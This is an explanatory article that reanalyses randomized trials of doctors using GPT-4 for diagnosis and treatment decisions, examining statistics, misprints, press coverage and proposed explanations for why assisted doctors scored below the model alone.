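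The apparent saving of 82 seconds was about a seventh of the time a case took. In the preprint, Goh and colleagues suggested that the chatbot might make doctors more efficient, and noted that regular users of chatbots seemed to save over two minutes per case. In the published version, they said instead that their data did not confirm any difference in time and that much larger studies would be needed to find out. Two weeks after publication, Andrew Parsons, one of the trial's authors, nevertheless said in the UVA Health release that the combination of doctor and chatbot had "improved efficiency".

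The release treats the two outcomes inconsistently. It describes a 2.6-percentage-point difference in median scores as similar performance and a 46-second difference in median times as a gain, although neither was statistically significant. The evidence for a time saving is a bit stronger than the evidence for a better score, but a P value of .15 is too high to support an unqualified claim that efficiency improved. The trial also timed doctors on a task they don't do at work, reading a finished summary and typing into a grid, so even a well-established saving might not carry over to a clinic.

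### The final diagnosis

The grade for the final diagnosis is closest to what most people mean by diagnostic accuracy, and its estimates favor the chatbot more. Goh and colleagues report them as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a doctor who is right 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.3. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

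Doctors with the chatbot had 1.4 times the odds of a better grade when the analysis kept the three grades (incorrect, partly correct, most correct) separate (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8, P = .39). When it merged the top two grades, they had 1.9 times the odds of a diagnosis that was at least partly correct (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0, P = .10).

Suppose doctors without the chatbot were at least partly right in 70% of cases. The second result, an odds ratio of 1.9, would raise that to 82%, sparing roughly one patient in nine a wrong diagnosis. The share would be 68% at the lower end of the interval and 90% at the upper end. The trial is therefore compatible with the chatbot preventing two thirds of wrong diagnoses or adding a few.

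In the preprint, Goh and colleagues called this a potentially meaningful benefit that had not reached significance, and they concluded that an LLM might improve the correctness of final diagnoses. The published paper's conclusion leaves this out. The omission is understandable, because these analyses were exploratory and the team had not planned the trial's size around them, but it makes the trial look more negative than it was. The claim that doctors with ChatGPT were "no more accurate" refers to the reasoning score. For the correctness of final diagnoses, the best estimate is a fair-sized improvement, but it is so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance.

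### Attendings, residents and regular users

Goh and colleagues also split the doctors by grade and by how often they had used an LLM before the trial. The figures below are the unrounded ones from the preprint.

| Doctors | Median with chatbot | Median without | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings | 78.9% | 75.0% | 0.5 (−8.9 to 9.9) | .92 |
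| Residents | 76.3% | 73.7% | 2.8 (−5.5 to 11.1) | .50 |
| Used an LLM less than monthly | 76.3% | 76.3% | −0.5 (−7.7 to 6.7) | .90 |
| Used an LLM more than monthly | 78.9% | 73.7% | 4.5 (−6.7 to 15.7) | .40 |

The published paper gives the interval for attendings as −9 to 1, which cannot be right. An interval of this kind is centered on its estimate, which is 0.5, but the middle of −9 to 1 is −4. The preprint gives the upper limit as 9.9, which rounds to 10, so the published 1 is evidently a misprint for 10. This misprint matters more than the one in the P values, because a reader who trusted it would conclude that the chatbot almost certainly did not help senior doctors and may well have harmed them.

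The results for attendings also show why the adjusted figures are a better guide than the medians. The median score was nearly 4 percentage points higher for attendings with the chatbot than for those without it, but the adjusted difference was only half a percentage point. Each group had 13 attendings, and in a sample that small a few answers can shift the median a lot.

The estimates in the last two rows, which have attracted the most interest, are too imprecise to show whether practice with chatbots helps. Regular users gained 4.5 percentage points from the chatbot and occasional users lost 0.5, a difference of 5 points that seems to suggest it does. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives that difference a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so regular users could have gained 18 points more than occasional users or 8 points less.

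Even a clear difference between regular chatbot users and other doctors would not prove that practice caused it. The team assigned the chatbot at random, but the doctors had chosen how often to use one before the trial, and regular users may have been younger, more curious or faster typists. Goh and colleagues describe the results as similar across subgroups, but it would be safer to say that the subgroups were too small to tell.

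### GPT-4 without a doctor

GPT-4, using a prompt written by the researchers, had a median score of 92% over its 18 answers, or 17.5 points out of 19. A typical doctor's answer scored 14 points in the control group and 14.5 in the chatbot group.

GPT-4's scores still overlapped with those of doctors who used the chatbot. A quarter of GPT-4's answers scored 82% or lower, while a quarter of the doctors' answers scored 87% or higher.

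In the formal comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 percentage points (P = .03). This is a lead of about three points on the scoring grid, though the data are compatible with anything from a third of a point to five and a half. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 did better on these cases, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

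The interval is so wide mainly because the researchers counted GPT-4 as one participant. Doctors differ in ability, and any single participant might happen to be an unusually good one. On the team's planning figures, with an intraclass correlation of 0.15, the standard deviation between doctors is

16.2 × √0.15 ≈ 6.3 percentage points

This alone produces a margin of about 12 percentage points on either side, and the actual margin was 14. Running GPT-4 a hundred more times on the same six cases would hardly have narrowed the margin. One could argue this is too harsh, because GPT-4 was not drawn at random from a population of chatbots and the question is how well this particular one did.

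The analysis was too lenient in another respect. The mixed-effects model accounts for some vignettes being harder than others, but not for GPT-4 being especially strong on one disease and weak on another. With only six diseases, one or two that suited GPT-4 could explain much of its lead, and the interval does not include that uncertainty.

The comparison was also one of several secondary analyses, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. They tested time per case, the final diagnosis in two ways, and GPT-4 alone. With four independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A strict correction for four tests would require a P value below .0125, and the comparison's P value was .03.

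These are reasons to distrust the figure of 16 percentage points, but not strong reasons to doubt that GPT-4 outscored the doctors. The Google study of November 2023 had already found that a different model, tested on different cases, did better alone than doctors did when using it. In their replication, Healy and colleagues found that the LLM alone scored 21.3 percentage points higher than doctors who had access to it (P < .001). Luck is a poor explanation for several small studies all finding a difference in the same direction.

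GPT-4's lead also shows how little its ability improved the doctors' answers. If each doctor in the chatbot group had obtained and submitted what GPT-4 could produce with the researchers' prompt, the group would have gained around 15 percentage points. The estimated gain was 1.6 points, about a tenth of that, and even the upper end of the interval was only about half. The trial therefore could not show whether the benefit was modest or absent, but it could distinguish a modest benefit from the much larger one that GPT-4's own score would have led people to expect.

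### Whether adding a doctor reduced accuracy

Goh and colleagues gave a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of working doctors and saw little change in performance. They also compared the doctors with GPT-4 working alone, but that comparison was not randomized. Parsons said in the UVA Health release that, to the team's surprise, bringing in a doctor had "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy". This makes it sound as if the researchers had added doctors to a working chatbot and measured the effect, which the trial did not do.

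The paper also contains no formal test of the difference Parsons described. He was talking about doctors who had the chatbot, but the reported interval and P value compare GPT-4 alone with the control group, who did not have it. Goh and colleagues write that the LLM alone performed significantly better than both groups of humans, but they report no figures for the comparison with doctors who had the chatbot.

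The published figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-4's lead over the chatbot group. GPT-4 was 15.5 percentage points ahead of the control group and the chatbot group was 1.6 ahead of it, so GPT-4 led the chatbot group by about 13.9 points. The two groups of doctors were almost the same size, so the margin of error should again be about 14 points. The interval would then run from roughly zero to 28, with a P value close to .05. Whether the difference is statistically significant may depend on details of the calculation, so the claim that GPT-4 was "significantly better than both groups" is more confident than the published numbers justify.

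Even if the difference between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it is real, as the British replication suggests, the doctors may not have caused it, because the prompts also differed. GPT-4 alone was given the researchers' prompt, while doctors in the chatbot group wrote their own. To isolate the effect of adding a doctor, the researchers would have had to show doctors GPT-4's answers to the researchers' prompt and check whether the doctors' final versions were better or worse. The scores don't show whether a doctor rejected an excellent answer from the chatbot or never received one.

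Parsons also spoke of accuracy, but the comparison with GPT-4 alone used the reasoning score. GPT-4's higher score does not show that it named the right disease more often than the doctors using it did.

His sentence changes the comparison midway. He compares doctors using the chatbot with the chatbot alone when he says accuracy fell, but with doctors who didn't have it when he says efficiency improved. Compared with the chatbot alone, adding a doctor would have made the process slower, because GPT-4 takes less than nine minutes to write an answer. It would have been accurate to say that doctors with the chatbot scored about the same as doctors without it, and that both groups scored lower than GPT-4 did with an expert's prompt on six written cases.

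### Points for listing evidence

The grid rewards thorough writing, which fits a common objection to medical AI benchmarks, that their grading schemes favour long answers. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the Substack author allenlimd makes this objection in detail against the later study by Brodeur and colleagues. He mainly criticises a set of management cases in which one question awards 19 points across 22 possible items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food.

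The objection applies less to the 2023 trial than to those management cases. The grid had room for only three diagnoses, so GPT-4 could not gain points by listing fifteen and getting one right. Everett and colleagues later tested a version of GPT-4 that offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, but they kept the same limit by having graders score only the first three of each. allenlimd counts the 2023 trial's six cases among the tests of focused judgment, where he finds that AI has little or no advantage.

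However, the limit applies to the number of diagnoses, not the amount of evidence for each. GPT-4 could list eight supporting findings where a doctor typed two, and the graders did not deduct points for padding.

Blind grading does not resolve the objection either. It keeps graders from favouring an answer because they know who wrote it, provided the style does not reveal the author. But if the grading scheme gives full marks for completeness, a fair grader who follows it will still give the longer answer more points.

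The published scores show that naming the right disease can explain only part of GPT-4's lead over the control group. The lead averaged about 2.9 grid points, and the final diagnosis was worth two. Even if GPT-4 had earned both points every time while the doctors averaged only one, the final diagnosis would explain one point of the lead. The other 1.9 would have to come from the list of plausible diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps, and most of the points available for those are for evidence.

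Some of that may well be better reasoning. Writing down the findings against a favoured diagnosis is a recognised way to catch a mistake, and doctors who skip it may have failed to consider them. But the grid can't show whether a doctor failed to consider a finding or considered it and left it out.

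## Publication, press coverage and the explanations offered

Goh and colleagues posted their preprint on 14 March 2024. Its abstract reported first that GPT-4 had not significantly improved the doctors' reasoning, and last that GPT-4 on its own had scored higher. The paper published in October 2024 kept that order, and the box of key points above its abstract left out GPT-4's own score.

The University of Virginia School of Medicine opened its release of 13 November the same way and first mentioned the chatbot's lead over the doctors in the third paragraph. HealthDay published *Doctors don't do better at diagnosing health problems with AI assistance* (2024) two days later. On 17 November, The New York Times put the chatbot's win in its headline, *ChatGPT Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* (2024). A photo caption in that article overstated the result with the claim that the chatbot "outperformed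 all the doctors", although its scores overlapped with theirs.

ITPro Today's headline called ChatGPT "little help" to doctors. That headline and the one in the Times are both defensible because they describe different comparisons. Only the comparison between doctors with and without the chatbot was randomized. UVA Health's copy of the release and Barney's summary, *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, were still online in 2026. Neither is dated, so a reader could easily mistake them for news about current models.

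The Times also presented explanations as results. It reported that the study had "unveiled doctors' sometimes unwavering belief" in their own diagnoses, but the trial did not measure belief. The researchers recorded what the doctors submitted, how long they took, how often they had used an LLM before and what they typed into the chatbot. Sánchez therefore considers it an untested hypothesis that the interaction between doctor and chatbot, rather than the model's ability, explains the gap. Researchers and commentators have offered at least five explanations, and each implies a different remedy.

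### Untrained prompting

In the paper, Goh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better alone because an LLM's output depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. They based their own prompt on published frameworks, which advise users to spell out the task, the context and the instructions. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, so they may have got worse answers from the same model.

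If this explanation is right, doctors trained in prompting should score higher, and a good ready-made prompt should help doctors who have had no training. Goh and colleagues proposed either training or "predefined prompting" built into the software that doctors already use for their notes. Andrew Parsons favoured training, saying in the university's release that the results "likely mean that we need formal training in how best to use AI".

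The trial's only evidence on this point is the comparison between regular and occasional LLM users, which was too imprecise to help. The chat transcripts contain the doctors' prompts, and in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots for clinical decision-making*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) tried to use them to classify how each doctor had instructed the chatbot. They abandoned that part of the analysis because doctors sometimes tried several kinds of input within one case, and the coders often could not tell whether a doctor was giving the chatbot directions at all.

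A more direct test would be to grade the chatbot's replies to the doctors on the trial's own 19-point scheme. Poor prompts would be a good explanation if those replies scored around 75%, while scores around 90% would mean that the doctors had excellent answers on their screens but gave worse ones themselves. Siden and colleagues compared only the scores of the doctors' final answers, so their analysis doesn't show which of these happened.

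### The chatbot as a search engine

Jonathan Chen told The New York Times that doctors in the transcripts "were treating it like a search engine", asking, for instance, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realised they could paste in the entire case and ask for a full answer. This claim is narrower than the one about prompting, because it concerns how much of the case the chatbot received, not how well the doctor phrased the request.

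The one vignette the researchers have published shows why this could matter. A 76-year-old man has pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. It began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon and gave him heparin, a blood thinner. He feels feverish and tired, he is newly anaemic, and waste products are building up in his blood because his kidneys are failing to clear them. The diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which shards of cholesterol break off from the plaque in an artery and block smaller vessels. A doctor who asks the chatbot only whether heparin can cause anaemia may get a good answer, but the chatbot has to be told about the procedure, the pain and the kidney problems to connect them.

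If Chen is right, doctors who pasted in whole cases should have scored higher than those who asked short questions. Siden and colleagues expected this too, and the transcripts let them check. They had usable transcripts and scores for 95 cases by 22 doctors in the 2023 trial, and for another 158 cases by 42 doctors in a later trial on treatment decisions. They sorted each case into one of four types:

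- copy-pasting the whole vignette
- copy-pasting selected parts of it
- summarizing it in the doctor's own words
- searching, with queries of no more than a sentence

Copy-pasting and searching were the most common ways of using the chatbot. No type of use was associated with higher scores than the others in either trial. On four of the six vignettes in the 2023 trial, one or two doctors did not use the chatbot.

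This counts against Chen's explanation but doesn't refute it, because the doctors chose their own approach. Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 doctors who had worked through mock cases with GPT-4, and found that they often searched when they already had a clear idea of the answer and needed only a detail or two. Doctors who searched may therefore have been doing well on those cases anyway, which would hide a real benefit from pasting. A modest difference could also easily go unnoticed in 95 cases split four ways.

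If pasting in the case had been enough to bring a doctor up to GPT-4's own level, the copy-pasters would have been roughly 15 percentage points ahead, a gap harder to miss than a small one. Siden and colleagues suggest that what matters may be how doctors filter and use the chatbot's answer. Two of the doctors they interviewed found the answers to pasted cases too wordy to be much use. Another preferred writing a summary because pasting felt like "outsourcing" the thinking.

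### Attachment to a first diagnosis

Adam Rodman, who also read the transcripts, gave The New York Times a different explanation. He said doctors disregarded the chatbot when it contradicted them. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and was not involved in the trial, found this plausible because people are generally overconfident when they think they are right. Psychologists call the tendency to stick to a first opinion anchoring.

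Rodman's explanation and Chen's are hard to apply to the same doctor. A doctor who asked the chatbot only about risk factors never received a rival diagnosis to dismiss, and Chen said that only a fraction of doctors saw the chatbot's full answers. Both explanations could be right about different doctors, but then each would account for only part of the gap.

If anchoring is the explanation, the transcripts should contain correct diagnoses that doctors saw and left out of their answers, and doctors should do better if they see the chatbot's opinion before forming their own. Anyone with the transcripts and the submitted answers could check the first prediction by counting such cases. Rodman described an impression but gave no count.

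Even a count would not show why a doctor rejected the advice. In the 1990s, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to list their diagnoses before and after consulting the program. The 2023 trial has no list from before the consultation, so no one can tell from a transcript whether a doctor clung to a first impression or considered the chatbot's suggestion and had a sensible reason to reject it.

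### A chat window is a poor second opinion

Rodman wants AI systems to be "doctor extenders" that offer second opinions. An ordinary chat window does this badly. The chatbot responds to what the doctor types, so it can't disagree with a diagnosis she never mentions. The window also doesn't show the two opinions side by side or prompt her to resolve the difference.

Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out the findings that do not fit the doctor's list of diagnoses. This explanation attributes the problem to the tool's design rather than to the doctor. If they are right, the same model should help similar doctors more when the software collects the doctor's opinion and the model's and shows where they differ, even if the doctors have no training in prompting.

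The trial could not test this, because every doctor in the chatbot group used the same chat interface. But the transcripts could show how often doctors volunteered their own diagnosis and asked for objections.

### Scoring and chance

The remaining explanation is that part of the gap was not real. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, said the doctors scored lower because they had not expressed "as comprehensive a series of diagnoses-related reasoning steps". If the gap came from how fully the reasoning was written out, it should shrink when graders look only at the final diagnosis, and if it came from luck with the six vignettes, it should shrink with new cases.

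The scoring explanation could also account for the small benefit to doctors. A chatbot might lead a doctor to the right disease without prompting her to enter more evidence in the grid, so her total score would barely rise. The trial's estimates fit this explanation, since the advantage for doctors with the chatbot was larger on the final diagnosis than on the total score, but neither difference was significant. Chance alone is a less likely explanation, because other studies with other cases found the same ordering.

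### The same gap outside medicine

Some of these explanations are about doctors in particular, so it helps to know whether other people also do worse than the AI they are using. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

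Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended strongly on which was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Three figures from each of two tasks in one set of experiments show the difference:

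| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 items in both tasks. On the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors to reach 90%. On the hotel reviews, people changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, leaving about four more errors per 100 items than the AI made alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

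The 2023 trial fits only half of this pattern. GPT-4 did better than the doctors, including those who used it, as one would expect from the meta-analysis. But people in the meta-analysis usually gained a good deal from an AI that was stronger than they were (g = 0.74), while the doctors gained only 1.6 points. That is a g of about 0.1, based on the standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points that Goh and colleagues used in planning, and the top of the confidence interval is only about 0.5. The small gain is therefore the unusual result, since people often fall short of a stronger AI. It may be partly due to the control group having UpToDate and Google. Results also varied enormously across the experiments in the meta-analysis, so a single trial far from the average is not very surprising.

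Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that includes chatbots, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values should be read with some caution.

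### Training doctors or dividing the work

Goh and colleagues concluded that doctors and chatbots need better ways of working together, through training, better tools or both. Professional bodies take a similar view. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and Medical Economics quotes the American College of Physicians as saying that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decisions. On this reading, GPT-4, which scored 92%, could have helped doctors more if they had learned to use it or had software that made it easier to use.

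The other reading is that doctors and AI should not share some work at all, as Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now", a New York Times essay of February 2025. As quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they write that "simply giving physicians A.I. tools and expecting automatic improvements doesn't work". Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarizes the three arrangements they proposed. In one, the doctor first interviews and examines the patient. In another, the AI first analyses the information and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and the doctor then adjusts them to the patient's circumstances. In the last, the AI handles routine cases such as normal chest X-rays by itself, and doctors handle the complex and unusual ones.

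Rajpurkar had found reasons for this in radiology. In a study with Agarwal, Moehring and Salz, an AI tool outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions slowed them down without materially improving their work. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent pieces of evidence, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should decide a case alone.

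In July 2025 Rajpurkar and Topol developed the argument in an editorial for *Radiology*. According to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), from the journal's publisher, RSNA, they want hospitals to pilot each arrangement, and Rajpurkar said that the evidence favoured neither full integration nor "complete automation". The two readings partly overlap, since the February essay called for training doctors in when to rely on AI and when to trust themselves.

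The meta-analyses offer this proposal some support. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments. The 2023 trial offers less support because its researchers deliberately excluded simple cases, and Rajpurkar and Topol would give the AI the routine ones.

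*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* article co-written by the investor Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures, goes much further. It argues that AI alone is likely to become better than doctors, with or without AI, at the thinking parts of medicine, and that keeping a doctor involved to catch errors will probably make the AI perform worse. Epocrates' summary of the article uses the 2023 trial's 92% and 76% as its clinical example. The 92% came from a model that was by then more than three years old, working on six case summaries with a prompt written by experts.

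The article also relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who drew a different conclusion from it. They wrote that their results did not make combining people and AI a bad idea, and called for better ways of doing it. The losses they found were relative to the AI alone, on tasks where researchers could score both, so they do not show that removing the doctor would be better for patients.

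Goh and colleagues had warned in their paper that their results should not be taken as support for autonomous diagnosis "without physician oversight". The cases were ready-made summaries without a setting, so GPT-4 never had to take account of the hospital, the patient's circumstances or what would happen after the diagnosis.

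## The same researchers' next two trials: treatment decisions and a redesigned chatbot

On 30 November 2023, one day after the 2023 trial began, many of the same researchers started a second trial with the same chatbot. It tested management reasoning, which means deciding on a patient's tests, treatment and follow-up rather than naming the disease. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, and the difference was statistically significant. Because the two trials overlapped, the team can't have designed the second to avoid problems found in the first. They did that a year later, when Everett and colleagues gave doctors the 2023 trial's six vignettes with a redesigned chatbot.

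### Decisions with several reasonable answers

In Stanford's news release, *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025), Ethan Goh compares diagnosis to finding a destination on a map app and management to choosing a route there through traffic. The paper's medical example is a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung. Any competent doctor knows that it may well be cancer. If the patient is unlikely to come back, the doctor might order a biopsy at once. A hospital that follows up reliably could schedule it for later. A patient who dreads procedures might have another kind of scan first, and for someone with a short time to live, repeating the imaging now and then may be enough.

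The team adapted five cases of this kind from a medical podcast. Doctors received each case in sections and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived. In one case, a 72-year-old who has just had gallbladder surgery develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The doctor has to choose the first tests, decide about blood thinners and plan the follow-up.

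For each case, a panel of five experts agreed over several rounds on what deserved credit. The atrial fibrillation case was worth 23 points, and the two sample answers in the paper earned 21 and 8. The panels gave credit for every answer they thought reasonable and made the scoring lists as thorough as they could. A score of 40% therefore doesn't indicate a pass or a fail, and these percentages aren't comparable with those from the 2023 trial.

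The rest of the design resembled the 2023 trial's. The researchers recruited through the same three institutions, gave each doctor an hour, and let everyone use conventional resources. Half of the 92 doctors, chosen at random, also had ChatGPT Plus. They got basic instruction in using it, but no serious training in writing prompts. The doctors in this trial were more senior than those in the earlier one, with 73% attendings compared with 52%, and a median of nearly six years in practice instead of three.

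### A clear gain and a loose tie

The doctors completed 375 cases. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those without it averaged 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2, P < .001). On the atrial fibrillation case, that equals about 1.5 of the 23 possible points.

The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone five times on each case. It averaged 43.7%, 0.9 points better than the doctors who used it, with an interval from 7.2 points worse to 9.0 better. The best guess is a tie, which is how people usually describe the result, but either GPT-4 or the doctors could be several points ahead.

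GPT-4 alone scored 7.3 points higher than the doctors working without it, a slightly bigger lead than the assisted doctors had. But its lead was not statistically significant (interval −0.7 to 15.4, P = .07), because the analysis again counted the model as a single participant. Armitage still writes that the chatbot "outperformed" these doctors. The subheading of her article, which says that doctors "paired with a chatbot performed better", also sounds as if they beat the chatbot. In the article itself, she correctly writes that they did as well as it did.

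Jonathan Chen says in the release that for years he had told people a human plus a computer would do better than either alone. The trial does not support this strong version of Friedman's theorem. The doctors improved with the program, as Friedman's own inequality predicts, but there is no sign that they added anything to what GPT-4 could do alone.

### More words and more minutes

Doctors earn points on management cases for what they mention, and chatbots mention a lot. Goh, Gallo and colleagues conceded in the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), that the chatbot group might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". For the published version, they added an analysis that adjusted for each answer's length in characters. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. The adjustment reduced the chatbot group's gain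 from 6.5 to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7, P = .02), so length could account for a little over two fifths of the original gain.

This adjustment could understate or overstate the chatbot's benefit. If the chatbot reminded a doctor to ask about falls before prescribing a blood thinner, her answer would be both longer and better, and adjusting for length would remove part of a real benefit. But a character count is a crude measure of padding and may miss some of it. The 3.7 is best taken as a sign that the gain was not only wordiness.

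Doctors with GPT-4 also took 119 seconds longer per case (interval 17 to 221), whereas the chatbot group in the 2023 trial had been slightly faster, if anything. Each extra minute was associated with about 0.6 more points, so two minutes would correspond to roughly 1.2. When the researchers adjusted for time, the gain fell by about that much, to 5.4 points.

Another gap in the scoring was that graders took no points off for bad answers, so a doctor who copied a dangerous suggestion along with four sensible ones would lose nothing. To check for this, Adam Rodman rated every response for possible harm without knowing which group it came from.

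| Rating of the response | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium likelihood of harm | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| High likelihood of harm | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Mild or moderate harm possible | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Severe harm or death possible | 7.7% | 7.5% |

Goh and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was "little to no difference", since the two groups are close on every row and the ratings were exploratory and came from one person. In *Better Together*, the Beth Israel Deaconess news release, Mitchell (2025) goes further, writing under the headline that doctors with chatbots "made safer decisions". Mitchell supports this with the row on mild or moderate harm (giving 3.7%, though the paper has 4.0%), but the GPT-4 group had the higher rate in the row on high likelihood of harm. The table does not show that GPT-4 made the doctors' decisions safer, and it is too coarse to rule out that GPT-4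 made a few of them more dangerous.

### Why GPT-4 helped this time

In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 also did better on diagnostic questions, which makes it doubtful that chatbots help doctors with treatment but not with diagnosis, despite the diagnostic trial's result. Their gain was largest on these questions, such as the possible causes of the lung lump, at 12.1 points (interval 3.1 to 21.0), compared with 6.1 points on questions about management decisions. The 12.1 figure is imprecise because only about two fifths of the completed cases included diagnostic questions.

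The trials' results may also differ less than they seem to. A significant result in one trial and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the effects differ. The management gain is about 0.4 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.62, and the gain in the 2023 trial is about 0.1, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. If the true effects were the same, chance would produce a gap this wide nearly one time in five. The management trial had almost twice as many doctors and was much more likely to detect a modest benefit.

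Still, the doctors in the management trial did about as well as GPT-4, while those in the 2023 trial did far worse than it, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction as possible reasons, without choosing among them.

The task and its scoring together seem the most likely reason the chatbot helped with management cases. A management answer is largely a list of things to consider and do, and a doctor can add the chatbot's suggestions without removing any of her own. The 2023 grid had room for only three diagnoses and one final choice, so accepting a suggestion often meant dropping one of her own ideas. If doctors are reluctant to abandon a diagnosis but happy to lengthen a list, they would gain more from the same chatbot on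 management cases. Nobody has tested this, and it can't be the full explanation, because most of the points on the 2023 grid were for evidence. Doctors could have added that freely too, and their scores suggest that few did.

Goh and colleagues suggest instead that consulting the chatbot worked as a "time out" in which doctors reconsidered the patient. Adjusting for time had only a small effect, which counts somewhat against this idea. The researchers propose a better test, with a control group that has to pause and reconsider each case without a chatbot. They also noticed that doctors with GPT-4 more often expressed empathy towards patients and colleagues, and they suspect this came from the model's training, in which people rate answers and tend to prefer considerate ones.

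### A chatbot that compares two opinions

Everett and colleagues started from the gap in the 2023 trial between GPT-4's score and the scores of the doctors using it. They wanted a chatbot that would produce its own assessment of the whole case, compare it with the doctor's and point out where the two differed. They wrote a long system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything, and did not retrain the model.

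Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors used this version of GPT-4 on the six vignettes. Nearly all of them were internists. In one group the doctor went first:

1. The doctor filled in the grid with conventional resources and no AI.
2. She pasted the vignette and her answers into the chatbot.
3. The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently before considering her answers, and to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.
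4. The model then produced a synthesis, a table of all the candidate diagnoses that showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each one, with a short critique of the evidence.
5. She could discuss the case with the chatbot, and then had to revise her answers or keep them.

In the other group, the doctor pasted in only the vignette and read the model's analysis before filling in the grid. She could ask for the synthesis but did not have to look at it.

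A facilitator opened every session by demonstrating how to paste the case into the chatbot, reminded the doctors that it could be wrong, and encouraged them to challenge it. This kept doctors in this trial from starting out by treating the chatbot as a search engine, as Chen said many had in 2023.

### Closer to the model's own score

Doctors averaged 85% on the 19-point scheme when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they went first and then saw the AI's opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. After adjustment, the gains over conventional resources were 9.9 percentage points with the AI first (interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 with the doctor first (interval 4.0 to 9.6), or about 1.9 and 1.3 of the 19 points.

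Everett and colleagues report the model's score on its own as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The median equals 17 points out of 19, and the abstract seems to have rounded it up. They describe the 87% as an average, like the doctors' scores, so it is the right figure to compare with them. By that measure the doctors scored two to five percentage points below the model, not the five to eight implied by the abstract. All three figures come from the same 30 answers, five per vignette, which the chatbot had given to doctors in the AI-first group.

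The next table compares the doctors' gains in all three trials, in percentage points, with what they could have gained by matching the model. The workflow trial is the one by Everett and colleagues.

| Trial | Model's lead over unaided doctors | Doctors' gain from using it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Management trial | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Workflow trial, doctor first | about 12 | 6.8 |
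| Workflow trial, AI first | about 12 | 9.9 |

Doctors closed about a tenth of the gap in the 2023 trial and more than half of it in each of the other groups. These ratios are rough because every number in the table has a wide margin of error, but the 2023 trial does look different from the others.

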